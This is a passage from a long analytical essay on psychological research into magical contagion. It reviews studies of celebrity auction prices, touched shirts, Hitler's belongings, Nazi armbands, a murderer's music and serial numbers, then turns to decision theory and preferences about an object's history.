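Most of these expensive objects were jewelry. If the raters gave nearly all jewelry a high contact score, contact varied too little within the group to predict much. Grouping objects by final price is also a problem, because the final price is what the analysis is meant to explain. If contact does raise prices, a modest object that the owner rarely touched will pass $10,000 only when something else, such as a good story, has raised its price. The expensive group will then include only the low-contact objects that sold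 unusually well, which makes the effect of contact look smaller than it is. Grouping the objects by pre-sale estimate would avoid this.

Kennedy's golf clubs are a counterexample to any simple rule that contact stops mattering at high prices. They would have been worth less than $2,000 without their connection to Kennedy, and he had presumably gripped them many times. But a large part of their appeal is that they belonged to a president, even for a buyer who doesn't care whether he touched them.

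### Two copies of the same record

A fairer test would compare objects of the same kind. Dhar, Newman and Smith describe two sales that come close. In 2012 copy number 23 of the Beatles' *White Album* sold for $13,750, and a year later copy number 1 sold for $35,000. Both belonged to the first edition of about three million copies, held the same songs and were of the same quality, and they differed only in the serial number on the front. Portability, visibility and the kind of object therefore can't explain the gap.

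Dhar and colleagues connect such prices with what they call "temporal contagion", in which being early in a series matters. This stretches Frazer's law, since the price difference does not depend on anyone having touched copy number 1. Nathan Novemsky, a marketing professor at Yale who was not involved in the auction study, stretched the idea similarly when he told the Yale Daily News that people find more of the essence of Gucci in a bag from the brand's original factory than in one from South Carolina.

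If essence can come from a factory or a serial number, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the essence account. The other accounts easily explain the records' prices, because copy number 1 is better to boast about than copy number 23, and every collector knows that other collectors would rather have it. With one sale of each, the gap may also partly reflect who was bidding that year. Still, the comparison shows that buyers will pay a large premium that depends on an object's history even when physical contact does not distinguish the two objects, so a premium at an estate sale need not be due to contact either.

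Newman told domain-b that the auction findings reflect more than a stronger association between a celebrity and the things they touched often. He said buyers have a "deeper belief" that essence has passed into the object. The prices can't establish this because more contact also makes an object a better reminder, as with the favorite sweater and the unopened box, so both accounts predict the same trend. The argument against association depends on the sterilized sweater, which involved no actual purchase.

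### Shirts that other shoppers have touched

In a shop, researchers can control what customers believe about an object's past and can use identical shirts, whereas no two lots at an estate sale are the same. Argo, Dahl and Morales (2006), in *Consumer contamination*, proposed that shoppers like to touch products but think less of those that other shoppers have touched. They varied cues that made earlier contact more noticeable, such as how many people had touched the product and how long ago.

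*Shoppers don't like others touching items* (2006) reports that shoppers were much less inclined to buy a shirt, and thought it was worth less, if they believed someone else had already touched it. The team identified disgust as the reason. Argo called contact "a double-edged sword" for shops, since customers want to handle the goods themselves but prefer that nobody else has.

Some of this reaction can be explained without magic. A shirt that several people have handled may be creased or slightly dirty, and if they all put it back, there may be something wrong with it. Shoppers' disgust helps to rule out a suspected defect as the explanation, because a shirt that fits badly is disappointing rather than disgusting. It doesn't rule out concern about dirt, since strangers do leave sweat and skin on cloth.

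Nemeroff and Rozin reported that contagion is permanent and insensitive to dose. That is hard to square with a theory in which it matters how many shoppers touched a shirt, and how recently, which is closer to an ordinary worry about dirt. Shoppers also seem not to mind that factory workers have handled every shirt on a rack, much as they ignore who has touched a coin.

Shoppers valued a shirt less after strangers they neither admired nor despised had touched it, but Ruth Madoff's touch did not affect the price of her belongings. The most likely reason is that buyers expect different things in the two settings. Someone at an estate auction knows that everything is secondhand and has accepted it, but a customer in a clothing store is paying for something new. If so, the same contact can be a defect in one setting and irrelevant in another, and a person's feelings about the source are only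 part of the explanation.

### When the stranger is attractive

Two years later, the same three researchers reported the opposite effect in *Positive consumer contagion* (2008), based on three field experiments in a shop. Shoppers rated a product more highly when they believed a very attractive person had touched it. The researchers describe this as the first experimental evidence of positive contagion in marketing or psychology. That seems fair if positive contagion means a rise in value, which the 1986 comparison of laundered shirts could not isolate.

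Argo and colleagues found this effect only when the attractive person and the shopper were of opposite sexes. This counts against the idea that shoppers treat an attractive person's interest as a tip about fashion. A woman choosing a shirt should learn more from a well-dressed woman who picks it up than from a handsome man who does the same, because the other woman might wear it herself.

The restriction to the opposite sex is also hard to explain by contagion. If attractiveness could rub off on a shirt, a man should be at least as keen to get it from a good-looking man as from a good-looking woman. The restriction makes more sense if, as the association account holds, shoppers enjoy thinking about someone they find attractive and like the shirt better for that reason. A defender of contagion could answer that shoppers want closeness to the person rather than the person's qualities. That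 fits the data, but it changes what the essence is supposed to do, since a fan who hopes that a champion's putter will improve his game wants the champion's skill.

Argo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a physical model of contagion explains their results, and they present this as a departure from earlier work. The 1994 interviews had suggested a non-physical model for contact with people, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Nemeroff and Rozin asked about lovers and saints, whose character people care about, while a shopper knows only what a good-looking stranger looks like and so may have little to respond to apart from the body.

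Both papers come from the same team and mainly report evaluations and intentions to buy rather than sales. A customer who says a touched shirt is worth less may still buy it if it is the last one in her size. The auctions did involve real payments, but nobody controlled what the bidders were paying for.

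## Tests of whether contact matters or something that goes with it

Touching an object usually changes several things about it. A sweater that Hitler wore has touched his skin, but it also reminds people of him, and anyone who keeps it may look like an admirer. Estate auctions and most of the experiments with sweaters and juice can't separate these effects. A few psychologists have tried to separate them by giving people choices in which avoiding the touched object means accepting a stronger reminder or more public embarrassment. Others have tested whether people react the same way to objects that the source never touched.

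### Hitler's dictionary and a new copy of *Mein Kampf*

Fedotova and Rozin asked 131 American adults online about their example of Hitler's dictionary and a new *Mein Kampf*, and about three similar pairs. One item in each pair had touched something unpleasant, and the other was only a reminder of it. Participants first said which item reminded them more of the source, and then which they would rather hold, wrap around themselves or drink. The percentages in the table do not add up to 100 because some people had no preference or thought both items were equally strong reminders.

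| Touched item | Untouched item | Preferred touched | Preferred untouched | Touched is stronger reminder | Untouched is stronger reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English dictionary that Hitler owned and used | New copy of *Mein Kampf* | 42.7% | 47.3% | 20.6% | 68.7% |
| Laundered blanket used by members of an al-Qaeda cell | New blanket that looks like al-Qaeda's flag | 20.6% | 59.5% | 15.3% | 58.8% |
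| Water recycled from human waste | Bottled water in a new urine collection cup | 22.9% | 68.7% | 32.1% | 38.9% |
| Orange juice that had held a sterilized cockroach | Juice from a new bottle with a cockroach on the label | 5.3% | 92.4% | 51.2% | 15.3% |

If people avoid an object only because of what it brings to mind, they should choose the item that reminds them less. Someone who would rather hold *Mein Kampf* than the dictionary, even though *Mein Kampf* reminds them more of Hitler, must have some other reason to avoid the dictionary. Of the 62 people who preferred *Mein Kampf*, 39 (62.9%) found it the stronger reminder. Likewise, 51.3% of those who preferred the flag blanket and 30.0% of those who preferred the urine cup found the item they chose the stronger reminder. Fedotova and Rozin argue that all three figures should be close to zero if association fully explained the choices.

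The overall preferences are less informative because they depend on the researchers' examples. Fedotova and Rozin are confident that almost everyone would rather hold a restaurant plate that Hitler once ate from than a new *Mein Kampf*, and would rather handle a blurry photograph of him than his favorite shirt. The near-even split between the two books therefore can't show whether contact or association is stronger in general. The 92.4% who avoided the cockroach juice can't distinguish the two accounts either. Most people who saw a difference also found that juice the stronger reminder, so both accounts predict that they would avoid it.

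The published counts also contain some evidence for the association account, which predicts that people will be less likely to choose an item if it is the stronger reminder for them. Among people who found the flag blanket the stronger reminder, 52% preferred it, compared with 70% of everyone else. The corresponding figures were 53% and 79% for the urine cup, and 43% and 56% for *Mein Kampf*, though the difference for *Mein Kampf* could easily be chance. Fedotova and Rozin accept that association may play some role and reject it only as the main explanation.

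A bigger problem is that the untouched items were all new. Many people prefer a new sweater to a stranger's, so they might also choose a new flag blanket over one that any group of strangers had slept under. Fedotova and Rozin could have asked other participants to choose between the flag blanket and a laundered blanket from a youth hostel. If they still chose the flag blanket by almost three to one, the original result would have little to do with al-Qaeda's touch.

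The question about reminders also measured only how much an item brought the source to mind, which may differ from how unpleasant the thought was. *Mein Kampf* surely reminds people of Hitler, but perhaps as a name from a history lesson. The dictionary may remind them of him less, but the thought may be more disturbing because they picture him licking his thumb to turn the page. An association account that includes the unpleasantness of the thought could explain many of the mismatches. But if the most unpleasant thoughts are always about touching, this account would be hard to distinguish from a contagion account.

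### Memory for touching objects

The association account also needs to explain why contact has a worse effect than closeness, as it did for the cookies and the sanitary pads. People may link two objects more firmly in memory when they see them touch. Fedotova and Rozin tested this with photographs of 24 odd pairs of objects, such as a teddy bear and a lemon. They showed 194 people each photograph for four seconds and asked them to count the edible objects, so that nobody would know it was a memory test.

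Each person saw six pairs of objects placed 12 inches apart, six placed two inches apart, six just touching and six interacting, like a belt wound around a pineapple. They then saw one object from each pair and picked its partner from a list of ten. On average they got 2.38 of the six distant pairs right, 2.35 of the close pairs, 2.39 of the touching pairs and 2.70 of the interacting pairs. Only the last figure differed significantly from the others.

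This counts against association in cases like the cookies, where two packages only touched lightly, but it is weaker evidence about the best-known examples of contagion. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that dipping a cockroach in juice, or wearing a sweater, looks more like an interaction than mere contact, and interaction did improve memory. Fedotova and Rozin reply that the amount of contact should matter for association but hardly matters for contagion. Their reply relies on this dose insensitivity, and much of the evidence for it comes from the ambiguous ratings about AIDS.

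### Gloves for a shirt that someone is tearing up

Fedotova and Rozin's third study tested the reputation account. They asked 156 students to imagine handling freshly laundered undershirts in private, knowing that nobody would ever find out. Martin Luther King Jr., a heroic firefighter, Hitler and a convicted child molester had each worn one of the shirts for three years. Half the students imagined holding the shirts and half imagined ripping them up. All of them rated how pleasant this would be with bare hands and with latex gloves, on the usual scale from −100 to +100.

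Wearing gloves can show disgust at a shirt's owner, but ripping up the shirt already shows that. If gloves are mainly a signal, they should matter less when people rip a shirt than when they hold it. Instead, they mattered more. Gloves improved the rating for holding Hitler's shirt by about 10 points and for ripping it by about 17. For the child molester's shirt, the improvements were 12 and 26 points. The difference between ripping and holding was statistically significant only for the child molester's shirt. (For Hitler's, the printed F value of 0.005 for the effect of ripping does not fit the printed averages, which imply about 2.2, but neither value is significant.) Gloves may have mattered more for ripping because it involves more handling.

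Reputation does not easily explain these results. Neither does association, because a shirt reminds people of its owner whether or not they are wearing gloves. A defender of the association account could answer that gloves dull the feel of the cloth, making the thought of its owner less vivid. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla suggest that a sex offender's clothes bring body products to mind, in which case people could want gloves because they imagine the clothes are dirty. But the firefighter had also worn his shirt for three years, and the students showed no significant preference for gloves when handling it.

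Participants also showed no preference for touching King's shirt with bare hands, as they should have if they hoped to absorb something from him. Fedotova and Rozin suggest that good essence might pass through latex, or that dislike of a stranger's clothes could cancel out the wish to touch them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that wanting to touch an admired person's things has little to do with acquiring anything from that person. This last explanation seems the most natural, and it makes the study much better evidence for negative contagion than for positive.

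Even for negative contagion, the study doesn't show how much of the aversion comes from contact. The paper reports only the difference gloves made, not how unpleasant the students found the shirts without them. If holding Hitler's shirt with bare hands scored −60, a gain of 10 points from wearing gloves would leave most of the aversion unexplained by skin contact.

### A Nazi armband in view or against the skin

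In Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla's experiments, people had to choose between touching a Nazi armband and displaying it. The first experiment used answers from 100 Americans who imagined putting one on for a study of historical clothing. Sixty-one chose to wear it under the sleeve, against the skin, and 39 on top. On a scale from 0 to 6, those who chose to hide it rated the importance of concern for their reputation at 5.23 on average, and of contamination at only 1.07.

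The second experiment used a real Nazi armband. Ninety students came to a laboratory in sleeveless shirts, went into a private cubicle, and put on the armband and a corduroy jacket in whichever order they liked. Some then answered questions on a computer in the cubicle, while others had to walk through a busy laboratory first. Of those who had to walk through the laboratory, 25 hid the armband under the jacket and 18 wore it over the jacket. Most of those who stayed in private wore it over the jacket. The paper reports 42 students in the private group but counts only 30 who wore it over the jacket and 8 who wore it under, while its test statistics fit counts of 33 and 9.

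On those corrected counts, the share who hid the armband rose from about 21% in private to 58% with an audience. This is strong evidence that people care who sees them with a Nazi symbol. But the result is overstated in the paper's abstract, which reports that participants in both the hypothetical and behavioral studies preferred the armband under their clothing. In private, nearly four in five kept it off their skin, and the 25 to 18 split with an audience could easily be chance (p = 0.29).

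The private result is consistent with the contagion account, but also with ordinary habit, because people normally wear armbands on the outside. Students who wore the armband on the outside said that convention mattered more to them than contamination. Their low ratings for contamination don't settle the question, because they may have been reluctant to admit to a magical fear, or unaware of one. A second group with a Red Cross armband would have shown how many people wear any armband on the outside when they are alone.

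In the third experiment, Americans each read about and judged a man who had worn the armband in one of three ways: over his shirt, under his sleeve against the skin, or under his shirt but over a T-shirt. They rated his immorality, again from 0 to 6, at 1.95 if he displayed the armband, 0.50 if he hid it against his skin, and 0.91 if he hid it over a T-shirt. The two men who hid it did not differ significantly on any rating, including how much of the armband's evil essence or substance had contaminated them.

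This last comparison is the best controlled in the paper, because the two hidden armbands differed only in whether they touched skin. However, all the contamination ratings were so close to zero that contact could hardly have lowered them, although it could have raised them. People may also worry about touching such an object themselves without thinking that it would change someone else.

Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla use their results to reinterpret an experiment that Rozin and others published in 1999, in which 56% of participants were unwilling to wear a Nazi armband in front of a video camera. Rozin's team took this as avoidance of contagion. But among Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla's students who had an audience, 58% willingly put one against their skin. Many of the people who refused in the earlier study may therefore have objected to being filmed.

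The armband and glove experiments can both be right because the objects are so different. A Nazi armband is meant to be seen, whereas nobody can tell from a plain undershirt who used to wear it. People could decide where to put the armband out of concern for their reputation, and still want gloves for the shirt because they are reluctant to touch it. Kupfer and Giner-Sorolla show that many people would rather touch an armband than display it, but those people may dislike doing either. Fedotova and Rozin asked about complete privacy, so we can learn little from their results about how people weigh contact against reputation when others are watching.

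The al-Qaeda blankets fit this division less neatly. A blanket that looks like the group's flag is also a public symbol, and participants had to imagine wrapping it over their clothes. Anyone worried about looking like a supporter should have chosen the plain blanket, but people preferred the flag by almost three to one. They may have imagined being alone, or they may just have wanted a new blanket. Researchers could find out by offering both blankets to people who must then walk through the same busy laboratory.

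### Designed, composed or invented by a bad person

If contact is essential, an object that a bad person designed but never touched should not lose value. Stavrova and colleagues showed Americans a picture of a sweater and told some of them that an evil person, recently sent to prison, had worn it. They told others that this person had designed it without ever touching it. Participants then answered questions such as how much they would like to own the sweater. Their average rating was 3.20 out of 9 for the worn sweater and 4.25 for the designed one, compared with about 5 for a sweater that had no story or that a very moral person had worn or designed. The worn sweater also aroused more disgust than the designed one.

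Stavrova and colleagues attribute the loss of value to a belief in transferred essence, because only people who scored high on that belief showed the loss. But participants answered the essence questions about the same sweater, after hearing its story. One question asked how strongly the sweater reflected its designer's or owner's sense of self, and a person can think that a design reflects its designer without thinking that anything passed into the wool. The association account predicts the same pattern, because anyone who sees a close link between the sweater and the criminal will also think of the criminal more readily when looking at it.

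A second experiment, with 401 people, used a coat that a local artist had either worn or designed. People valued the coat about 2.2 points less if the artist was evil rather than moral, whether he had worn it or designed it. If he had a contagious lung disease rather than good health, they valued it 4.36 points less when he had worn it and 0.77 points less when he had only designed it, and the second difference was not quite significant.

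Stavrova and colleagues argue that if association explained the result, the sick designer's coat would have lost value too, because illness is also unpleasant to think about. But people usually pity the sick rather than condemn them as they would a bad man. Wearing a bad man's design may also feel like approving of him, even though participants knew the shop would keep the money.

Their experiments with music are better evidence against simple association. While a piece of drum music played, participants read a news story about either a man who had risked his life for a stranger or a man convicted of a school shooting. Participants who learned that the man in the story had composed the music rated it 4.68 if he was the rescuer and 3.19 if he was the killer. When the story had no connection with the composer, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two stories. Everyone who read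 about the killer had him and the drums in mind at the same time, so the lower rating came from the belief that he had composed the music.

The effect also appeared in what participants chose to hear next. After a 20-second piece, they could listen to another 20 seconds by the same composer or 40 seconds by someone else. When the first composer was a murderer, 72% chose the other musician, compared with 36% when he was a hero. Stavrova and colleagues describe choosing the other musician as sacrificing time, although it took only 20 seconds longer.

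In Tanzania, 230 university students heard either a piano or a drum piece. They offered an average of 196 shillings (about 10 US cents) for a violent murderer's music and 418 shillings when they knew nothing about the composer. Offers for a humanitarian's music averaged 1,360 shillings but varied very widely, and the average was not significantly higher than when students knew nothing about the composer.

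Music has no surface that could pick up traces of its composer, and nobody can wash it. If a murderer composed a piece, one can still say that his essence entered it, but this seems to add nothing to the fact that he composed it.

A final experiment asked 200 people to rate the morality of a device that could do great good or great harm. They gave it 5.36 out of 9 if a virtuous inventor had made it and 3.00 if an evil one had. After learning that the device no longer worked, they still rated the virtuous inventor's device higher, but the gap shrank from 2.36 points to 1.30, probably because they no longer worried about what the evil inventor's device would do. Stavrova and colleagues take the remaining gap as a sign that the essence is lasting, but it may only mean that people disapproved of where the device came from and had no other way to express this on the scale. An inventor's intelligence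 made no significant difference to how intelligent his device seemed, which is odd if essence carries a person's qualities in general.

### Nearness to a murder

Kim and Kim (2011), in *A proximity effect in adults’ contamination intuitions*, asked about people who were merely close to something unpleasant. In one story, a man walking to work rests in the shade of an abandoned building. He is wearing headphones and doesn't realize that a coworker is torturing and killing people inside. Another coworker drives to work and is nowhere near the building. In a second story, a passenger on a plane vomits cleanly into a bag while one coworker sleeps in the row behind and another sits far away. Students rated how desirable it would be to wear each man's sweater from the first story, or bite his apple from the second, after a thorough washing. The table combines the two stories.

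| Owner of the sweater or apple | First study (30 students) | Second study, with an explicit statement that no particles had touched the object (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The murderer or the sick passenger | −60.8 | −44.9 |
| The coworker nearby | −15.6 | +13.1 |
| The coworker far away | +16.5 | +29.5 |

Ten other students had all agreed that no particles could have reached either coworker's belongings. Telling the second group this explicitly cut the gap between the near and far coworkers from 32 points to 16. Perhaps some of the first group had thought of dirt anyway, or had assumed that the researchers wanted them to. Every student also rated all three men's belongings, and the stories strongly suggest a ranking. But a gap remained even when the instructions gave students a good reason to treat the two coworkers alike.

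Kim and Kim take the much lower ratings for the source's own belongings as evidence that contact matters. Their comparison can't show this, because the lowest-rated sweater belonged to the murderer, so its rating could reflect his ownership rather than his contact with it. A fairer comparison would use the sweater of an innocent colleague who had unknowingly brushed against him.

They suggest that people know some diseases spread through the air and extend this knowledge to cases where nothing could have spread. They also discuss an experiment by Mishra, Mishra and Nayakankuppam in which people chose a mug from a group. If one mug contained a gift coupon, people preferred to choose from mugs placed an inch apart. If one had a defective lid, they preferred mugs placed ten inches apart. Presumably nobody thinks a coupon has a spiritual or physical essence that could pass to nearby mugs, so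 closeness seems able to affect choices without any belief in essence.

### Early serial numbers and human training data

*Closer to the Creator* (Smith, Newman and Dhar, 2016) reports that people prefer number 3 of a limited edition of 100 to number 97. The proposed explanation is that an early number seems closer in time to the artist and so seems to hold more of the artist's essence. The paper also reports a substantial premium for low numbers across nearly 8,000 eBay sales, and the premium extended well beyond the very lowest numbers. Resale value is still a good explanation for this, but boasting is less convincing than it was for copy number 1 of the *White Album*, because few visitors will be impressed that one ordinary number is lower than another.

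Buyers prefer a low-numbered Beatles record because they assume it was pressed earlier, though this may be wrong if the factory didn't number the sleeves in order. They can have this preference without believing that anything of the Beatles is in the vinyl.

Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to artificial intelligence in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*. They told some participants that an AI product had learned from people. For example, they described ready-made meals from an AI system trained on the food preferences of millions. They expected buyers to feel that human essence had passed into the product, and so to want it more. To measure this feeling, they asked participants to choose among pairs of circles labeled "Human" and "AI" that overlapped to different degrees.

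In the second and third of their four experiments, the information led people to choose circles that overlapped more, and those who did so were more willing to buy. Through this route, the information raised willingness to buy by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Willingness to buy rose overall only in the first experiment, about a self-driving car, from 3.21 to 3.72. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about 0.057. The fourth experiment, about companion robots in an aged-care home, gave weak evidence that the information put off people who already trusted AI very highly.

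The circles are also poor evidence of magical thinking. Participants had just read that the system learned from millions of people, so choosing a large overlap may only show that they remembered this. More importantly, training data does change an AI system. The recipes would differ if the people had liked different food, whereas a well-washed sweater is much the same whoever wore it. Someone who values the meals for this reason is drawing an ordinary conclusion about how they will taste.

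Years before the AI experiments, Huang, Ackerman and Newman (2017) reviewed earlier research in *Catching (up with) magical contagion* and concluded that essence can pass without physical contact. Experiments on design and serial numbers can be read as support for this conclusion, or as evidence that people care about where things come from and that touch is only one way for an object to be connected with a person.

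### Belongings in other people's hands

In backward contagion, people mind what happens to an object that has left them for good. In questionnaires from 1989, about 30% of students reported some discomfort at the idea of a disliked person getting their hair or hairbrush. Rozin and colleagues later found such discomfort to be far more common. In their first study, 206 American adults rated 20 scenarios from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 100 (very comfortable), and 91% of them averaged below the neutral point of 50.

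The difference may come largely from the scenarios, which could alarm even people who don't believe in magic. In many of them, a convicted rapist or a personal enemy kept the participant's hair or travel diary, and in some he also knew the participant's name. Learning that he knew the name lowered comfort by an average of 21 points.

Contact made little difference. People were about as uncomfortable with an enemy keeping a photocopy of their signature (21.4) as with his keeping the original (20.5), although they had never touched the photocopy. Donated blood was the exception to the general discomfort. When an enemy received it without knowing whose it was, the average rating was 61.6, on the comfortable side, perhaps because the donor would have helped to save a life.

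In the second study, the recipient never knew whose belongings he had. Each of 177 adults imagined a stranger, a murderer or an enemy finding six kinds of belongings and doing six things with them. The table shows how comfortable the adults were, on average, with each outcome.

| What the recipient does | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| Displays the object on a shelf | 25.3 |
| Stores it in an attic | 31.1 |
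| Gives it away | 34.0 |
| Loses track of it | 38.4 |
| Throws it in a septic tank | 41.3 |
| Burns it | 48.8 |

Burning the fingernail clippings was the only outcome that left participants roughly neutral, and they preferred even the septic tank to an attic. If they had thought, like Frazer's magician, that part of a person remains in the clippings, burning should have been among the worst outcomes. Rozin and colleagues call the result surprising and conclude that possession matters more than harm. Their participants seem to have wanted the objects out of other people's hands, which is nearly the opposite of what Frazer described.

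The discomfort also varied by object in a way that fits a wish for privacy. An old shirt, the standard object in studies of forward contagion, was the only object that did not cause significant discomfort on average, and a photo album caused slightly more than a vial of blood. But a wish for privacy doesn't explain why nail clippings caused about as much discomfort as a travel journal.

Rozin and colleagues doubt that fear of real harm explains the results, because a stranger has no motive to blackmail anyone or plant blood at a crime scene. Average comfort was 41.7 for the stranger, 35.5 for the murderer and 32.6 for the enemy, a smaller range than they expected. But displaying someone's fingernails on a shelf is strange behavior, and people might reasonably be uneasy about what the stranger will do next without having a particular crime in mind.

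### Transfer or history

The wish for gloves is the best evidence here that people believe something can pass from an object to a person. Hitler wore the shirt whether or not the student handling it has gloves on, so disliking that fact does not by itself give anyone a reason to want them. Participants' choices between objects in Fedotova and Rozin's study also suggest such a belief, but less clearly, because people may have been avoiding used things. Both results concern disliked or disgusting sources. Both could also occur without a belief in essence, since people may want a barrier between themselves and anything they find repellent. Fedotova and Rozin acknowledge that they did not measure what their participants believed.

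The results without touch can be explained without assuming an essence. The results for the murderer's music and the low serial numbers require only that people care who made a thing and when. The coworker's sweater outside the murder building suggests that the connection need not even be causal, because the sweater was near the crime but played no part in it. But a connection that exists only in the participant's mind does not seem to be enough, at least for music, since reading about a killer while hearing someone else's drumming did not significantly change how people rated the drumming. The sweater and the murderer's music both have the unpleasant fact in their own past. The fresh juice in the cockroach experiment is an exception, because its only connection with the insect was that it was the same kind of juice as the juice the insect had touched.

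If we keep the essence account by allowing essence to travel through design, nearness and order of manufacture as well as touch, it predicts a reaction to any object with a notable past and no longer explains why people want gloves. Repeating the glove experiment with a shirt that an evil man designed but never touched would help to separate the effect of contact from that of history. People who wanted gloves just as much for that shirt as for one he had worn would be responding to its history, but if they wanted gloves only for the worn shirt, contact would matter in a way that history alone does not explain.

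## What a preference for a touched object is a preference for

An experiment can show which facts about a sweater change what people would pay for it without showing what they are paying for. Suppose a woman owns a sweater that Marilyn Monroe often wore and refuses to trade it for a perfect duplicate. She might want a feeling, such as the pleasure of thinking about Monroe when she puts it on. She might want the money she could get by selling it. She might want a sweater that Monroe actually wore, whether or not any trace of Monroe is left in it. Or she might want an object that carries Monroe's essence.

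These candidates overlap with the explanations that psychologists test, but they are about what people want, whereas the association account is about what causes people to value an object. The owner may love the sweater because it reminds her of Monroe and still want the real sweater rather than a reminder.

She might also want to impress visitors with the sweater. Whether it impresses them, like its price, depends on what other people believe about it, so the two motives mostly go together unless she can't sell it.

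### Five cases

The table shows what would happen to each thing she might want, whether or not she would notice. In the swap, a burglar replaces the sweater with a perfect duplicate and nobody ever finds out. In the forgery, a dealer invented the paperwork, and the sweater she has treasured for years had belonged to a stranger.

| Case | Feeling | Resale price | Provenance | Essence | Studied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
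| Secret swap for a duplicate | Unchanged | Unchanged | Lost | Lost | No, a thought experiment |
| Ban on resale | Unchanged | Lost | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes, with imagined sweaters |
| Sterilization | Weaker if she dislikes the idea | Lower if buyers dislike the idea | Monroe still wore it | Lost if it washes off | Yes, with imagined sweaters |
| Forged provenance, never discovered | She has it | She has it | She never had it | She never had it | No, a thought experiment |
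| She denies that essences exist | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict | She wants something she thinks isn't there | Partly, mostly with unpleasant sources |

Gjersoe and colleagues have come closest to studying the secret swap, with the duplicating machine they described. But their participants knew which object was the copy, so they may have expected less pleasure from it. Asking the owner in advance whether she would mind a secret swap has a similar weakness. To answer, she has to imagine the burglary, and so know about it, which means she may only be reporting how bad it would feel to find out.

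We would learn more by making her choose between keeping the real sweater but coming to believe it is a copy, and having a copy while still believing it is real. She should choose the copy if she only wants the feeling, and the original, despite the disappointment, if she wants the provenance. She may well want both, and then her choice depends on how much pleasure she would give up to have the real sweater.

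In Newman and Bloom's experiment, banning resale only slightly lowered bids on an admired celebrity's sweater, so resale value was probably not the main reason those participants wanted it. But they were not collectors, and someone who spends $24 million on a jersey may care more about resale value.

Sterilization lowered the bids somewhat more, but this result is harder to interpret. Provenance is an object's whole history, so sterilizing the sweater adds to its provenance even though it doesn't change who wore it. An owner might want the sweater as Monroe left it, much as some collectors want furniture with its old varnish, without believing that anything of Monroe is in the wool. It would be just as unclear what an owner wanted if cleaning made no difference to her, because she could still believe in an essence that doesn't wash off. If that essence also survives repair and time, any sweater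 with the right provenance has it, so no choice between real sweaters can show whether she wants the essence or the provenance.

The forgery is like the swap, except that she never owned the real sweater. Nobody can study an undiscovered forgery, but the buyer of Babe Ruth's jersey may be partly in her position, because Ruth may never have called his shot.

Researchers could at least study how people respond to the risk of a forgery. Suppose a dealer offers the sweater's owner a free and conclusive test of whether it is genuine, with a full refund if it isn't. An owner who wants the provenance should accept, because if the sweater is fake, she can use the refund to look for a real one. An owner who wants the feeling, and already has it, has some reason to decline, because the test could take it away.

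Many owners probably deny that essences exist, judging from the participants who call their own reluctance irrational, though most of that evidence is about people avoiding objects rather than treasuring them. If Monroe's admirer says that there is nothing of Monroe in the sweater and still refuses the trade, the simplest explanation is that she wants the provenance or the feeling. She could want an essence without believing in it, as an atheist can wish there were a heaven, but few people would refuse a trade for the sake of something they don't believe exists.

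### Why a description of the present is not enough

In decision theory, a utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she prefers. Let *x* stand for everything that an inspection could reveal about a sweater today, including its stains. The original and the duplicate have the same *x*, so a utility function that depends only on *x* gives both the same number, *u*(*x*). No such function, however complicated, can represent her preference for the original, because *u*(*x*) would have to be greater than itself.

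The function can represent this preference if it also depends on the history *h*. If Monroe wore the original and a machine made the duplicate last week, we can set *u*(*x*, Monroe) = 100 and *u*(*x*, machine) = 20. Any other two numbers would work, as long as the original's is higher.

This shows that *u*(*x*, *h*) can represent her preferences, but other functions can too. When she knows which sweater is which, her beliefs about the history match the history, so a function of *x* and her beliefs fits her choices equally well. So does a function of *x* and the pleasure she expects. The functions give different results only when she is wrong about the sweater, as in the swap and the forgery.

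Essence complicates the argument in another way, because a preference for essence is not strictly a preference about the past. If something of Monroe is in the wool now, it is a present property of the sweater that inspection misses. We can represent the preference of someone who wants only that property as *u*(*x*, *e*), where *e* is the essence. The history matters to her only as evidence that the essence is there. She should be just as happy with a sweater that Monroe never touched, if the essence had somehow got into it.

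An owner who wants the provenance also needs evidence, because she can't observe the past directly. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that Monroe wore a certain sweater, its expected utility, with the numbers above, is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. A photograph that raises the chance to 95% raises the expected utility to 96, although the sweater has not changed. Something like this presumably happened when authenticators matched Ruth's jersey to photographs. A certificate is worth having to this owner only if it is likely to be true, whereas an owner who wants the feeling would do just as well with a forgery that convinces her.

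### When a different past makes a different outcome

Adding *h* to the description seems harmless, but it runs into a problem that the philosopher John Broome raised in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly. (Choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured.)

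Maurice's preferences go in a circle, which breaks transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Yet he seems reasonable enough. The usual repair is to split staying home into two outcomes, one in which he is a coward and one in which he is not. He ranks the cowardly one below the mountains and the other above Rome, so his preferences no longer form a circle. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, call this kind of redescription a defensive strategy because it protects the axioms from counterexamples.

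The same solution works for Monroe's sweater. Suppose the owner would turn down $5,000 for the original but would rather have $5,000 than the duplicate. If we count the two sweaters as one outcome, she prefers the sweater to the money and the money to the sweater. Her preferences are consistent once we distinguish the sweaters by their histories.

Unfortunately, anyone can use this repair. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. If we allow this, every set of preferences counts as consistent, so requiring consistency rules out none of them.

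Histories make this kind of excuse especially easy to find, because no two objects have exactly the same past. Even three identical new sweaters were made at different moments. Allowing every such difference to count also undermines the money pump, a standard argument for transitivity. In that argument, someone whose preferences go in a circle will pay a little to exchange A for C, C for B, and B for A, and will end up with her original sweater and less money. But she can reply that the sweater now has a different history, because she has owned it before, so she got something for her money.

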